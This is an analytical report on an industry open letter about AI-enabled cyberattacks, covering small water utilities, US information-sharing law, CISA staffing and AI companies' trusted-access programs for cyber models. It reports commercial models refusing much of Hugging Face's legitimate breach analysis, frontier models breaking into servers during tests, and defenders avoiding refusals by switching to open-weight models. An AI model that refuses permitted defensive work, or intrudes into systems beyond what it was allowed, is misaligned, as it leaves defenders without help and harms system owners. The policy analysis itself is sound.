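Many controllers have a key switch that blocks changes to the program. The FBI and EPA recommend using it, but only after someone has checked the program, because turning the key also locks in any changes an intruder has made. The check has to be careful. At one victim of the earlier Iranian-affiliated campaign, intruders left the controller doing its normal job but overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits, so an operator who only checked whether the pump was running would have missed the change.

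Verification also differs from the office case, because repeating the original attack on a working controller might stop the pump. The utility should therefore repeat the attack only on the spare controller, and test the live system only to see whether anyone can reach it. The agencies advise Siemens customers to try all updates in a development environment first. A utility this small won't have one, but a spare controller on a bench is a reasonable substitute.

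If the fix fails on the spare in April, the utility should hold off installing it and try again in October, 11 months after it found the flaw. Gallagher would be right to call this glacial, but during that time an attacker on the public internet could no longer reach the controllers directly.

The danger is that nobody comes back to finish the work. For devices that no longer get updates, the FBI and EPA recommend compensating controls and a firm date for retiring the device. In this example, the utility should order the replacements now and record October on its list as the retirement date for the two old controllers.

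### Too few people to do the work

Most of this advice is old. The first of eight actions that CISA (2024) listed for water systems was to reduce their exposure to the public internet. Utilities still had exposed controllers more than two years later, so telling them again probably won't be enough.

Part of the reason is a lack of staff. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official, told PBS that water had worried her more than any other sector because utilities lacked money and IT personnel. Chris Hughes, one of two water operators in Cavendish, Vermont, told NPR that it was scary to be "the only door" between Iranian hackers and the town's water. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association has kept internet-connected technology out of one wastewater system because securing it would take too much time, money and expertise.

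About 40,000 of the country's community water systems serve 3,300 people or fewer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026). Together they supply about 23 million people, and federal law doesn't require them to assess their risks. But a 2024 review of larger systems found critical or high-risk weaknesses in 97 that together served 26.6 million people. Helping only the smallest utilities would therefore leave out the systems where a single attack could do the most harm.

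IANS's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026) collects the views of security practitioners on the advisory firm's faculty, who doubt that access to AI models will solve this problem. Summer Craze Fowler argued that frontier models won't help an organization that lacks staff who know how to use them. The models' output is unpredictable, so someone has to build strict controls around them, and Fowler asked who was doing that "at a local water company". Fowler would prefer a corps of trained defenders and subsidized services. It is largely up to governments to decide who should pay for them. Josh More thought retiring old systems, separating networks and restricting permissions would do more good than learning another security technology.

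Contractors may be the quickest way to reach many utilities at once. The FBI and EPA noticed that several victims had similar network setups from third parties, which may have let the attackers reuse a method that had already worked. A contractor that corrects such a setup could protect every customer that has it. By comparison, WaterISAC, the water sector's center for sharing warnings, has only about 400 members.

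The IANS faculty see a use for AI in deciding which weaknesses to fix first, the task where staff are scarcest. This seems sensible, since a model could sort a list of 200 findings and pick out the three controllers that the two operators should visit today. It could also draft the inventory from old invoices and phone bills. But someone would still have to drive to the pump stations and disconnect the modems.

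## What governments are asked to do

Small water utilities can't afford the people they need, so the signatories ask governments to pay for the utilities' defense. They also ask governments to coordinate at every level, share information about threats, impose consequences on attackers and speed up trusted access programs. The signatories name no agency, amount or date, so a government could claim to have done all of this without changing much.

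The letter's requests are hardest for the United States to meet because, in the preceding year and a half, its federal government closed or cut several of the arrangements that the signatories want governments to strengthen.

### Coordination

Coordination mostly means deciding before an attack who will call whom. If a pump station fails overnight, the operator has to know whether to call the state, the FBI or the contractor, and somebody has to warn the other towns that use the same contractor.

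For nearly two decades, American infrastructure operators exchanged sensitive information with the federal government through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2026). Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, ended the council in March 2025, CyberScoop reported. Its replacement, ANCHOR-CI, started about 16 months later, on 1 July 2026.

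WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026) describes four types of council that operators and their government partners can set up under ANCHOR-CI. In a filing that Smart Cities Dive quoted, the Department of Homeland Security said the councils would review threats, discuss possible vulnerabilities and form recommendations. ANCHOR-CI, one of the main American channels, was less than two months old when the signatories asked governments to strengthen "existing" ones. Geller's *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (2026) reported that CISA was still setting up the structure in September.

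Such a channel has to deliver warnings within hours. The FBI and EPA published their notice a few days after the July attacks on Minnesota's water systems. That is quick for a joint federal notice, but an earlier warning might have saved some of the targets.

A government could test its coordination with an unannounced drill, which would be much stronger evidence than a list of new councils. The government would give one utility a made-up incident and measure how long 50 others take to learn what to disconnect.

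### From one victim to the next

Threat intelligence is information about attackers that helps others stop them, such as the internet address an attack came from or the method it used. Suppose a county clerk opens an infected invoice. If the county belongs to an ISAC, its evidence can reach other counties roughly like this:

1. The county's security software flags the file, and a technician saves it along with the address it tried to contact.
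2. The technician removes personal details, such as the clerk's emails, and sends the rest to the ISAC.
3. The ISAC's analysts check whether other members have seen the same thing, and they discard false alarms.
4. The ISAC labels the warning to show who may read it. WaterISAC's notice about ANCHOR-CI, for example, has the label "TLP:CLEAR", which means anyone may.
5. Other counties' firewalls block the address, and their staff search old logs for it.
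6. A county that finds a match reports back, so the ISAC learns how far the attack has spread.

If the technician is busy and step 2 takes three days, the warning may come too late. If the analysts miss a false alarm in step 3, members may block a service they need and may ignore the next warning.

AI agents make part of this process less useful because they can change tactics within seconds, as they did in Italy. An address that the attacker abandons after ten minutes won't help the next victim, but a description of the weakness, such as a default password on a cellular modem, stays useful as long as somebody still has a modem with that password. Governments should therefore probably judge sharing by how many recipients fixed something because of a warning, rather than by the number of addresses sent.

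#### The center for state and local governments

The Center for Internet Security runs the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) for state and local governments. The center's *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* says that the "overwhelming majority" of the threat intelligence CISA gave these governments used to come from data MS-ISAC had collected from them. Since early 2025, requests for joint work have almost stopped. The center has an interest in sounding indispensable, but if its account is even roughly right, CISA also learns less about attacks on small towns when those towns leave MS-ISAC.

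MS-ISAC began charging fees after it lost $10 million in support from CISA, according to Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (2025). Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* reported that its membership fell by more than half. Some cities and counties couldn't afford the fees, and some states had already passed their budgets for the year.

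The center has tried to soften the change. Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026) describes a waiver that makes the first year of membership free for governments with annual budgets under $25 million, and a free program that lets any government organization attend events and see the center's data. But a town that took the waiver in October 2025 no longer had it a year later.

### The 2015 information-sharing law

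A company that tells others about an attack risks being sued by customers over what it reveals, and rival banks that share security information might be accused of colluding. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the federal government or each other, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The law is usually called CISA 2015 and is easily confused with CISA, the agency.

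The law expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it for short periods through spending bills. The latest extension lasts until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). On 8 December, House lawmakers introduced a bill that would fund the government through 19 March and extend the law again (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). Matishak writes that the law has lapsed "a handful of times", while Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports two lapses.

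Almost everyone involved says they want a longer renewal of the information sharing law. The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for one, and a House committee voted unanimously to renew the law through 2035. In November, business groups urged Congress to include a ten-year renewal in the annual defense bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

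The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's Homeland Security Committee. He told Roll Call that a long renewal must include an amendment to stop the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. Paul will lose the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate next year. Maggie Hassan, who is expected to succeed him, co-sponsored a ten-year extension, so a long renewal seems more likely in 2027 than it was in 2026.

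The lapses may have done less damage than expected. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies exchange threat intelligence. He told Roll Call that there hadn't been "too much change" in sharing. This is plausible because companies can still share information during a lapse, though they lose the protection if somebody sues. A company that has shared for years will probably continue, but the lawyers of a company that has never done it may advise waiting. Daniel also suspects that the uncertainty has discouraged newcomers, and the signatories need them for "existing channels" to reach more defenders.

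Daniel would like Congress to renew the present text for a medium term so that it has time to update the text for AI. The new definitions could cover distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on the outputs of a competitor's model. A renewal of several years would be the easiest government task to verify, since anyone can look up whether Congress has passed it.

### A smaller CISA

Agencies also need staff to read the reports and write the warnings. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that nearly 1,000 CISA employees, almost a third of the workforce, have been fired or have quit since President Trump took office. MeriTalk attributes the losses to layoffs and voluntary departures during a 76-day shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security. A week before the letter, House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office,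 which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the effects of the losses.

CISA is hiring again, but not enough to recover soon. About 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances on 9 September, according to *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (Smalley, 2026). In June, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin promised to fill about 600 jobs and said CISA was "about half-staffed from what we need to be."

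If 1,000 people were a third of CISA's staff, about 2,000 remain, and Mullin's remark implies that it needs about 4,000. With 600 more it would have about 2,600, which is about 65 percent of that need and still fewer than before the cuts.

Daniel told Roll Call that CISA had sent fewer alerts over the past year. The National Institute of Standards and Technology now adds background information to only some public records of vulnerabilities. Daniel blamed both changes on a lack of staff and money. They came as the number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026.

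CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, apparently agrees with much of the letter's diagnosis but doesn't have the staff to do what it recommends. At a conference on 9 September, he called the country's technical debt "overwhelming" and warned of the worst that could happen without quick changes.

### Paying for essential services

The signatories ask governments to start with services that lack "the staff or budget to act". In May, experts told Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) much the same about small towns, schools and utilities. The signatories don't estimate the cost of this help.

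About 40,000 American community water systems serve 3,300 people or fewer. If the government divided the $10 million it used to spend on MS-ISAC among them, each would get $250, which might pay for a contractor's visit but not a secure gateway. If a gateway, a spare controller and a contractor's time cost $10,000 per system, the total would be $400 million, or about $17 for each of the 23 million people these systems serve. The $10,000 is a guess, and large plants would cost far more, but the total gives an idea of how much more it would cost to fund the work needed to act on warnings than to fund a center that sends them out.

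When CISA ended its agreement with the Center for Internet Security, it said it would support local governments in other ways. *CISA Strengthens Commitment to SLTT Governments* lists free services and two federal grant programs, one for state and local governments and one for tribes. The 2021 law that created the state and local program provided $1 billion over four years, through fiscal 2025. Someone at the town has to apply for these grants. They suit a purchase, such as a firewall, better than a salary, because a town can't hire a permanent employee with money that Congress may not renew.

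The White House has tried a different approach, in which companies help operators directly. It tested this with water systems in Texas and planned to extend it to other sectors, according to *White House plans to take water cyber pilot into other sectors* (DiMolfetta, 2026). In October it announced Project Lifeline 250, which offers free cybersecurity help to hospitals in South Carolina, according to *White House takes Texas water cybersecurity model to rural hospitals* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

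These projects come closest to the "hands-on support" that the signatories want for hospitals and water utilities. But South Carolina is only one state, and the companies may stop offering free help when they lose interest. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has also outlined a cyber academy with a service component, which might come to resemble the corps of trained defenders that Summer Craze Fowler of IANS proposed.

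CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* argues that Congress should fund local utilities, small businesses and open-source software. Regular funding would be better evidence of commitment than another pilot. The results would be easy to measure in the water sector, where an auditor could count the utilities whose controllers can still be reached from the public internet.

### Imposing costs on attackers

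A government can punish attackers by arresting them, freezing their money, seizing their servers or attacking their systems. It can also publicly blame a state for an attack, though this may have little effect if the two are already at war.

All of these except seizing servers usually require knowing who the attackers are. Identifying them was a problem after both the July water attacks and the Swiss cases in November. AI could make it harder, because a person who runs an open-weight model at home leaves no account records with a developer for investigators to request.

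The US government also wants companies to help. *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics* (Geller, 2026) reported that Cairncross defended a program that lets businesses help the government deter cybercrime. Companies often see an attacker's servers before the authorities do, so their help could speed up the response. But attackers often work from machines they have broken into, so a company that disables the server attacking it may be disabling, for example, a clinic's computer. At a minimum, someone in government should have to confirm the target first.

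One test of deterrence is whether a gang attacks less in the six months after its leader's arrest than in the six months before. This is better than counting arrests or sanctions, which would show only that a government is active.

The request is awkward for two of the signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, because their own models carried out the best-documented AI intrusions of the summer during tests. The signatories presumably mean criminals and hostile states when they refer to attackers, but they don't say what consequences, if any, a company should face when its model breaks into someone else's servers during a test.

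### The European Union's binding rules

European law already requires part of what the letter asks for. Davi Ottenheimer writes on flyingpenguin that two EU laws, NIS2 and DORA, impose "the incident reporting and remediation duties the letter asks for." He is mostly right about the duties of companies.

NIS2 covers 18 sectors, including energy, health, drinking water and internet infrastructure. A covered organization must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident, a fuller report within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Its managers must approve and oversee its security measures, which resembles the letter's request to make cyber defense a leadership priority. For the most important organizations, fines can reach €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

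DORA has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. Some of the largest must let testers imitate real attackers at least every three years. DORA also explicitly allows financial companies to exchange threat intelligence. Unlike the American law, it has no expiry date.

NIS2 also requires each member state to have a response team and take part in EU networks for handling large incidents, so coordination doesn't depend on a minister's support for a particular council. The United States is moving toward mandatory reporting more slowly. Congress ordered an incident-reporting rule in 2022, and CISA was still finalizing it in September 2026, Geller reported.

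But neither EU law funds anyone's defense, and NIS2 mostly exempts organizations with fewer than 50 employees, so it usually wouldn't cover a water plant with two operators. Most member states also missed the October 2024 deadline for writing NIS2 into national law. The EU is well ahead of the letter on reporting, but it has the same problem with small operators as the United States.

### Official reactions

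CISA and the White House did not immediately comment on the letter, according to the Reuters report *Major Tech Companies Call For Defensive Surge To Defeat AI-Driven Hacks* in Deccan Chronicle. A month later, Cairncross said the government was working with industry "to get models deployed throughout sectors as quickly as possible" (Starks 2026, *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity*).

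Starks's article doesn't mention the letter, though what it describes sounds like a reply. The government was already doing some of what the signatories wanted before they asked. Cairncross said that the "Mythos moment" in the spring, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, had "crystallized" the administration's work. According to CSIS, a June White House executive order had already begun to set out the government's role in ranking vulnerabilities and sharing guidance.

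In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to go further by setting federal AI safety standards, requiring independent testing and making more use of defensive AI (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). Cairncross is wary of such rules. He argued that once a government gets directly involved, it tends to want to "adjust the dials directly", which is hard to reverse (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*).

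In Britain, the NCSC's warnings in November and December supported the letter's forecast, but they were advice to organizations and included no new money for hospitals or utilities.

#### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the law firm Arnold & Porter described in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). In December, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

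These measures do little to accomplish what the letter asks of governments. Placing an auditor at OpenAI, for example, doesn't fund a firewall in Minnesota or warn the next town about an attack. The measures are closer to what the letter asks of frontier AI companies, such as better monitoring. They also include dates, which the letter does not, and address whether the companies can control their own models, a problem the letter hardly mentions.

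The Hugging Face incident is a more plausible cause of the accord than the letter, since Starks names OpenAI's admission as one reason for increased calls for government action. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA, the agency that works most closely with infrastructure operators, has no visible part in the task force. This makes the task force less likely to do much for hospitals and water plants.

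#### The Paris Call

Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that the signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

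The Paris Call's promise of shared alerts partly meets the letter's request for international coordination. Three of the letter's signatories also signed the Paris Call, but that doesn't show that one led to the other, and Google signed only the letter. In July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach five days after Hugging Face had announced it. A company could take just as long under the Paris Call, because the promise has no deadline. The EU's NIS2 directive, by contrast, gives hospitals 24 hours to send a first warning of a significant incident.

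## Who may use the strongest AI models for cyber defense

The signatories ask governments to expand trusted access programs faster, and they ask frontier AI companies for "responsible model access". They make both requests because the companies hold back their strongest cyber models. Skill at finding flaws is dual-use, meaning that it helps people break into software as well as repair it.

### Telling a defender from an attacker

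OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". The request could come from a developer preparing a patch or a thief with a stolen copy of the program, and the model can't identify who sent it.

Defenders and attackers can also produce the same finished work. OpenAI used its GPT-5.6-Cyber model to examine V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and found two unknown flaws that worked together. The first made V8 skip a safety check, which could produce an unexpectedly large number. A program that used that number as a position in a list could read or overwrite memory belonging to something else. The second flaw let an attacker escape the sandbox that should have contained the damage. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that Google issued a fix. A criminal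 who had found the two flaws first would have had much of what was needed to attack Chrome users.

An AI company can use classifiers, which are separate programs that screen messages, to block a request before the model answers. It can also train the model itself to decline requests, which the model can still do when the company has switched the classifiers off.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the help its models give depends on the customer. The company asked for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a common tool for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write one, but the version for approved defenders did. That version refused to try the exploit on a live web address. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which fewer customers could use, wrote a program for attacking the address and tested the program on a local service.

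Nothing in the last request showed who owned the address. At that level, nearly all the protection comes from vetting customers beforehand and monitoring what they do.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (April 2026) argued that defenders should get broad access, but that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards." Since 10 August, the program has had two tiers under the name Daybreak.

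Daybreak Blue is for most defenders and covers tasks such as investigating an intrusion, analyzing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red is for teams that write exploits or attack systems with the owner's permission. Both tiers keep some safeguards.

Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI says they must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and own a hardware security key, a small device that proves the account holder is the one logging in. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, organizations fill in a form, then the verification company Persona checks the business and OpenAI does its own review. A contract doesn't guarantee approval.

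OpenAI also considers "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem." This could favor a security company with thousands of customers over a water utility with two operators, even though the utility would come first under the letter's proposal.

Approved customers must agree to test only systems they own or have permission to test, and OpenAI monitors their use. An organization's administrator has to turn Daybreak on for particular people or projects.

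The difference between the tiers is large for requests that resemble attacks. In OpenAI's own test, which included tasks such as bypassing a login, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of requests with ordinary safeguards and 2.0 percent with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95.0 percent. A Blue customer who needs a realistic attack to test a defense will usually get a refusal, though the test leaves out most of the everyday work that Blue is for.

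Red customers benefit partly from having permission to do more, rather than from a more skilled model. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in one test of turning known flaws into exploits, but it scored worse at finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI attributes the lower score to GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes writing shorter reports.

As of November, Blue customers could use OpenAI's newest models, Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, but only with standard safeguards. Red is normally open only to organizations, so a researcher working alone can't get these models with reduced refusals. OpenAI says it is working on such access for Astra. Its most specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires another approval on top of Red.

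### Anthropic's programs

Anthropic began more restrictively. Fortune (2026) reported that in April it launched Project Glasswing, which gave its Mythos Preview model to a group of large companies and roughly 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Google joined as a user, although it develops its own frontier models. Anthropic later extended Glasswing to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries.

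In June, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards robust enough to release such a model more widely and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. The safeguards had to be both strong and precise, which it called a major challenge. Its answer was Claude Fable, a version for the general public that blocks dual-use cyber work. The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

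Most defenders who want Mythos now apply through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has had three tiers since October. They compare with OpenAI's as follows:

| Tier | Who can apply | Examples of work it allows | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Investigating intrusions, malware analysis, checking patches | Newest models keep standard safeguards |
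| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organizations | Exploit development, penetration testing | Separate approval; another for GPT-6 Cyber |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Investigating intrusions, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Internal use unless Anthropic approves more |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organizations | Exploit development, penetration testing | Up to 75 users |
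| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organizations | Testing power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks | Up to 25 users; review with the US government |

Individuals applying to Anthropic for access need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization gives its legal name, address and registration number, and confirms that it uses a second login step and replaces its access keys at least every seven days. A company's own red team must also document its security program and show evidence of its skill, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. Anthropic prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage in every tier.

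A small water utility could probably meet the requirements for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. But the utility may depend on a contractor, which would need approval for its own work and then a separate approval for each service it sells. OpenAI likewise directs companies to a partner program if they want to use Daybreak for their customers.

Companies run these programs, but governments could help speed them up, as the letter asks. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government and sets no target time for a decision, so the government could shorten the wait. Governments could also confirm which applicants operate a hospital or power grid, since Anthropic already asks red teams at infrastructure operators for their listing in a sector registry.

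#### Patches without prompts

Anthropic also lets business customers benefit from Mythos without prompting it directly. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), which Anthropic published six days before the letter, describes how a customer can choose some of its own code for Mythos to scan. The customer receives a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes, and a person must approve each patch. The customer can't ask Mythos to turn a flaw into an exploit.

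This is a sensible compromise for a hospital that wants repairs and has no use for exploits. It lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, because a skilled attacker can work out the flaw from a list of findings or from the patch. It also wouldn't help an investigator with an unusual question during an attack.

### Hugging Face's blocked investigation

Hugging Face needed that kind of help during the July breach. Commercial models blocked its analysis of the attack log, so it switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Its disclosure doesn't name the commercial models, but Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that a later Hugging Face report identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work." The models apparently didn't refuse all of it.

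Other defenders had the same problem as Hugging Face. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many were getting high refusal rates across frontier models.

The case shows why Anthropic had asked for safeguards that were precise as well as strong. Loosening them for anyone who claims to be investigating an attack wouldn't work, because an attacker could paste in the same commands and make the same claim.

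A trusted access program can solve this, but only if the organization joins before the attack. Anthropic's program existed by June, and its lowest tier now covers investigating intrusions. Applying during the breach would have helped little, because even Anthropic's current two-day target is longer than the few hours Hugging Face needed to analyze the log with GLM-5.2.

Hugging Face drew a similar lesson, advising defenders to have a capable model "vetted and ready before an incident" on their own machines. It added that it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models. Running the model in-house also had the advantage that neither the attacker's data nor the stolen login details in the log left the company.

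Trusted access is hard to reconcile with keeping data private. Anthropic requires customers in its program, with some exceptions, to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse. The default retention period for Mythos is 30 days. A hospital whose logs contain patient records may not be able to agree to this. Anthropic is preparing a system that would check for misuse on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure, but it wasn't yet generally available when Mythos 5.2 came out.

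Hugging Face is also unusually well equipped to run its own model. In the comments on its disclosure, one reader asked whether smaller victims could use a small model or would need a server full of expensive chips. Another replied that four "sparks", presumably Nvidia's desktop AI computers, would be enough for GLM-5.2. Even if that is right, a hospital would still need someone who knows how to set them up.

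### The accounts that lost Daybreak

On 19 August, some defenders who had already passed OpenAI's checks lost their access. Five researchers told TechCrunch that OpenAI had revoked it, according to SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*. OpenAI told one of them that the revocation was "an issue on our end".

Users' posts on OpenAI's forum support the story. In the thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, one user reported passing verification on 11 August and using Daybreak Blue normally until it disappeared on 19 August. Another reported having it for one day. Several said they received no warning.

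In a second thread, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user who had been in the program for more than a month verified again on the support team's advice. The user was then told that either the account was ineligible or OpenAI couldn't verify their identity. Support said it couldn't restore the earlier approval or change the new result.

All five researchers in TechCrunch's article were reportedly outside the United States and Europe. The forum users don't give their countries, so their posts confirm the loss of access but not the geographic pattern.

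OpenAI's explanation of a technical fault is accurate but incomplete. In August, OpenAI wrote on a help page: "We corrected a technical issue in our verification process and removed access" from the affected accounts. It called this "our error". The wording means that OpenAI removed access after correcting the fault, not that the fault cut the accounts off. Perhaps the faulty process had approved people who didn't meet the rules.

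Location could be one of those rules. By November, OpenAI was telling users that "Daybreak isn't available in every region." If the researchers lived in excluded countries, OpenAI could have admitted them by a technical mistake and then removed them for that reason. This would also explain why so many failed when they tried again. But OpenAI's help pages don't identify the mistake, and the second round of checks may have been faulty too. One user reported that it marked attempts as failed even after the identity check succeeded.

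The lack of an appeal seems worse than the original mistake. In August, OpenAI generally allowed no retries or appeals, although it invited the affected users to reapply. By November it sometimes offered a second attempt, but its support staff still couldn't overrule a refusal or explain the checks behind it. A researcher could suddenly lose access to the tool while confirming a dangerous flaw and never learn why.

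### The June order

Governments can also restrict these programs. In June, the White House ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on national security grounds. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it shut both models down for everyone. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited a preview of its GPT-5.6 models to partners in the United States, according to eNCA's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026).

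The government later lifted the controls on Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored access for some American organizations. The signatories don't mention this, though it bears directly on their call for a "global response". A British hospital could pass every check and still lose access to the model because of a US government decision. At a minimum, a government that wants to speed up trusted access could promise approved defenders some notice before cutting off their access.

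### Keeping the strongest models restricted

The argument for restricting access is that an AI company that has vetted a customer knows who is asking and what the customer has promised to test, while a classifier has only the text of the request. The company can also watch for misuse and cancel the account. Restricting access also gives defenders a head start, which was the purpose of Glasswing.

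But vetting establishes only who owns an account, not who is using it or what that person wants, so the companies require hardware keys and similar protections. The intruder who took over a cloud account in May faced a much weaker check, and unlocked the account's AI models by filling in a form.

The head start also benefits only the defenders inside the program, and it is short, since open-weight models were four to seven months behind in July. By 3 September, 2,000 organizations and workspaces had approval to use Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). The United States has roughly 40,000 small water systems alone, 20 times that number. OpenAI's examples of approved users were cybersecurity companies, defense organizations and law enforcement.

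The signatories could make "responsible model access" testable by publishing how many hospitals and utilities have applied, how many got access and how long they waited. The total number of approved customers doesn't show whether they include the places the letter names.

### Releasing them more widely

A company can widen access by loosening the safeguards on a model it hosts or by letting anyone download the model. It can restore the safeguards later, but it can't take back copies that people have downloaded.

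One argument for wider release is that refusals mainly burden people who follow the rules. An attacker who gets a refusal can switch to an open-weight model, and the NCSC found in November that attackers were doing well enough with cheap models. The weaknesses they exploited weren't new, so keeping the strongest models from attackers probably prevents few of today's attacks.

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber found more than 400 vulnerabilities in the core of one popular operating system that could let an intruder gain extra permissions. If the company had released the model to everyone at that point, attackers could have started looking for the same flaws before anyone had patched them. For models this capable, delaying general release by even a few months seems worthwhile, provided that the people who write and install the patches get access during that time.

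The case for restriction is weaker for ordinary defensive work than for exploit development. Someone investigating an attack usually needs the model to explain commands that already exist, while a new exploit gives the user another way to attack. These uses can overlap, because an attacker could ask why an exploit failed. But it would be reasonable to approve defenders quickly for investigation and keep slower checks for exploit development, as Anthropic's tiers now roughly do.

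### Tools that the defender controls

Davi Ottenheimer, writing on flyingpenguin, objects to the whole arrangement. He argues that trusted access programs and "responsible model access" both send defense through the AI companies, so a water utility would have to apply to a lab "for trust." He also argues that the letter asks governments to pay for cyber defense and, shortly afterward, to speed up a product OpenAI sells.

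The conflict of interest is real, but the letter leaves governments more choice than Ottenheimer suggests. OpenAI and the other signatories ask governments to give hospitals, utilities and local governments "capable defensive AI" through "trusted security providers and partners", but don't say whose models those partners must use. A government could meet this request by paying a contractor to run an open-weight model.

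Ottenheimer's alternative is a gateway, a program the defender runs between its agents and the models they use. The defender decides which model gets each request, keeps the passwords and logs, and limits where data can go. It could send a patient file or a network plan to a model on its own computer, and a harmless question about an error message to Claude or GPT. If one company withdrew access, the defender could switch to another without rebuilding everything, which would have been useful in June and again in August.

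He recommends Wirken as an example, and he appears to have an undisclosed personal or family stake in it. It has no license fee, so he may benefit more in reputation than in sales. The argument for a gateway doesn't depend on Wirken.

A gateway solves less of the access problem than Ottenheimer implies. If a utility uses it to send an attack log to Claude, Anthropic's safeguards still apply, and Claude may refuse. The utility can avoid a refusal only by switching to a model with fewer restrictions, usually an open-weight model that it or a contractor has to run. Even if the license is free, the utility still has to pay for the computer and for someone to maintain it.

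These options work better together. A hospital could apply for Blue or Defense Access now, before an emergency, and ask its security contractor to keep an open-weight model ready for sensitive logs and for times when the other model suddenly refuses a request. It could test this arrangement by giving both models the log of an old attack, with patient details removed, and seeing which of them answers.

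## What the signatories have provided since the letter

A hospital that passes an AI company's checks still needs money and help to use the model. The signatories asked AI and security companies to provide such support but didn't say which of them would do so or when, as TechInformed pointed out. Many of them already had programs for defenders, so an announcement counts as a response only if it came after 27 August and offered something new.

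### OpenAI's billion-dollar pledge

OpenAI, which organized the letter, has provided the largest response. On 3 September, it announced Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, which offers $1 billion in subsidized access to its trusted access program. It wants defenders to use the whole sum by early March 2027. The program gives priority to water and power companies, state and local governments, small banks, nonprofits and open-source projects. OpenAI also announced a pilot with MS-ISAC, the center through which American state and local governments share warnings, and more than 35 products and services from partner companies that use its cyber models.

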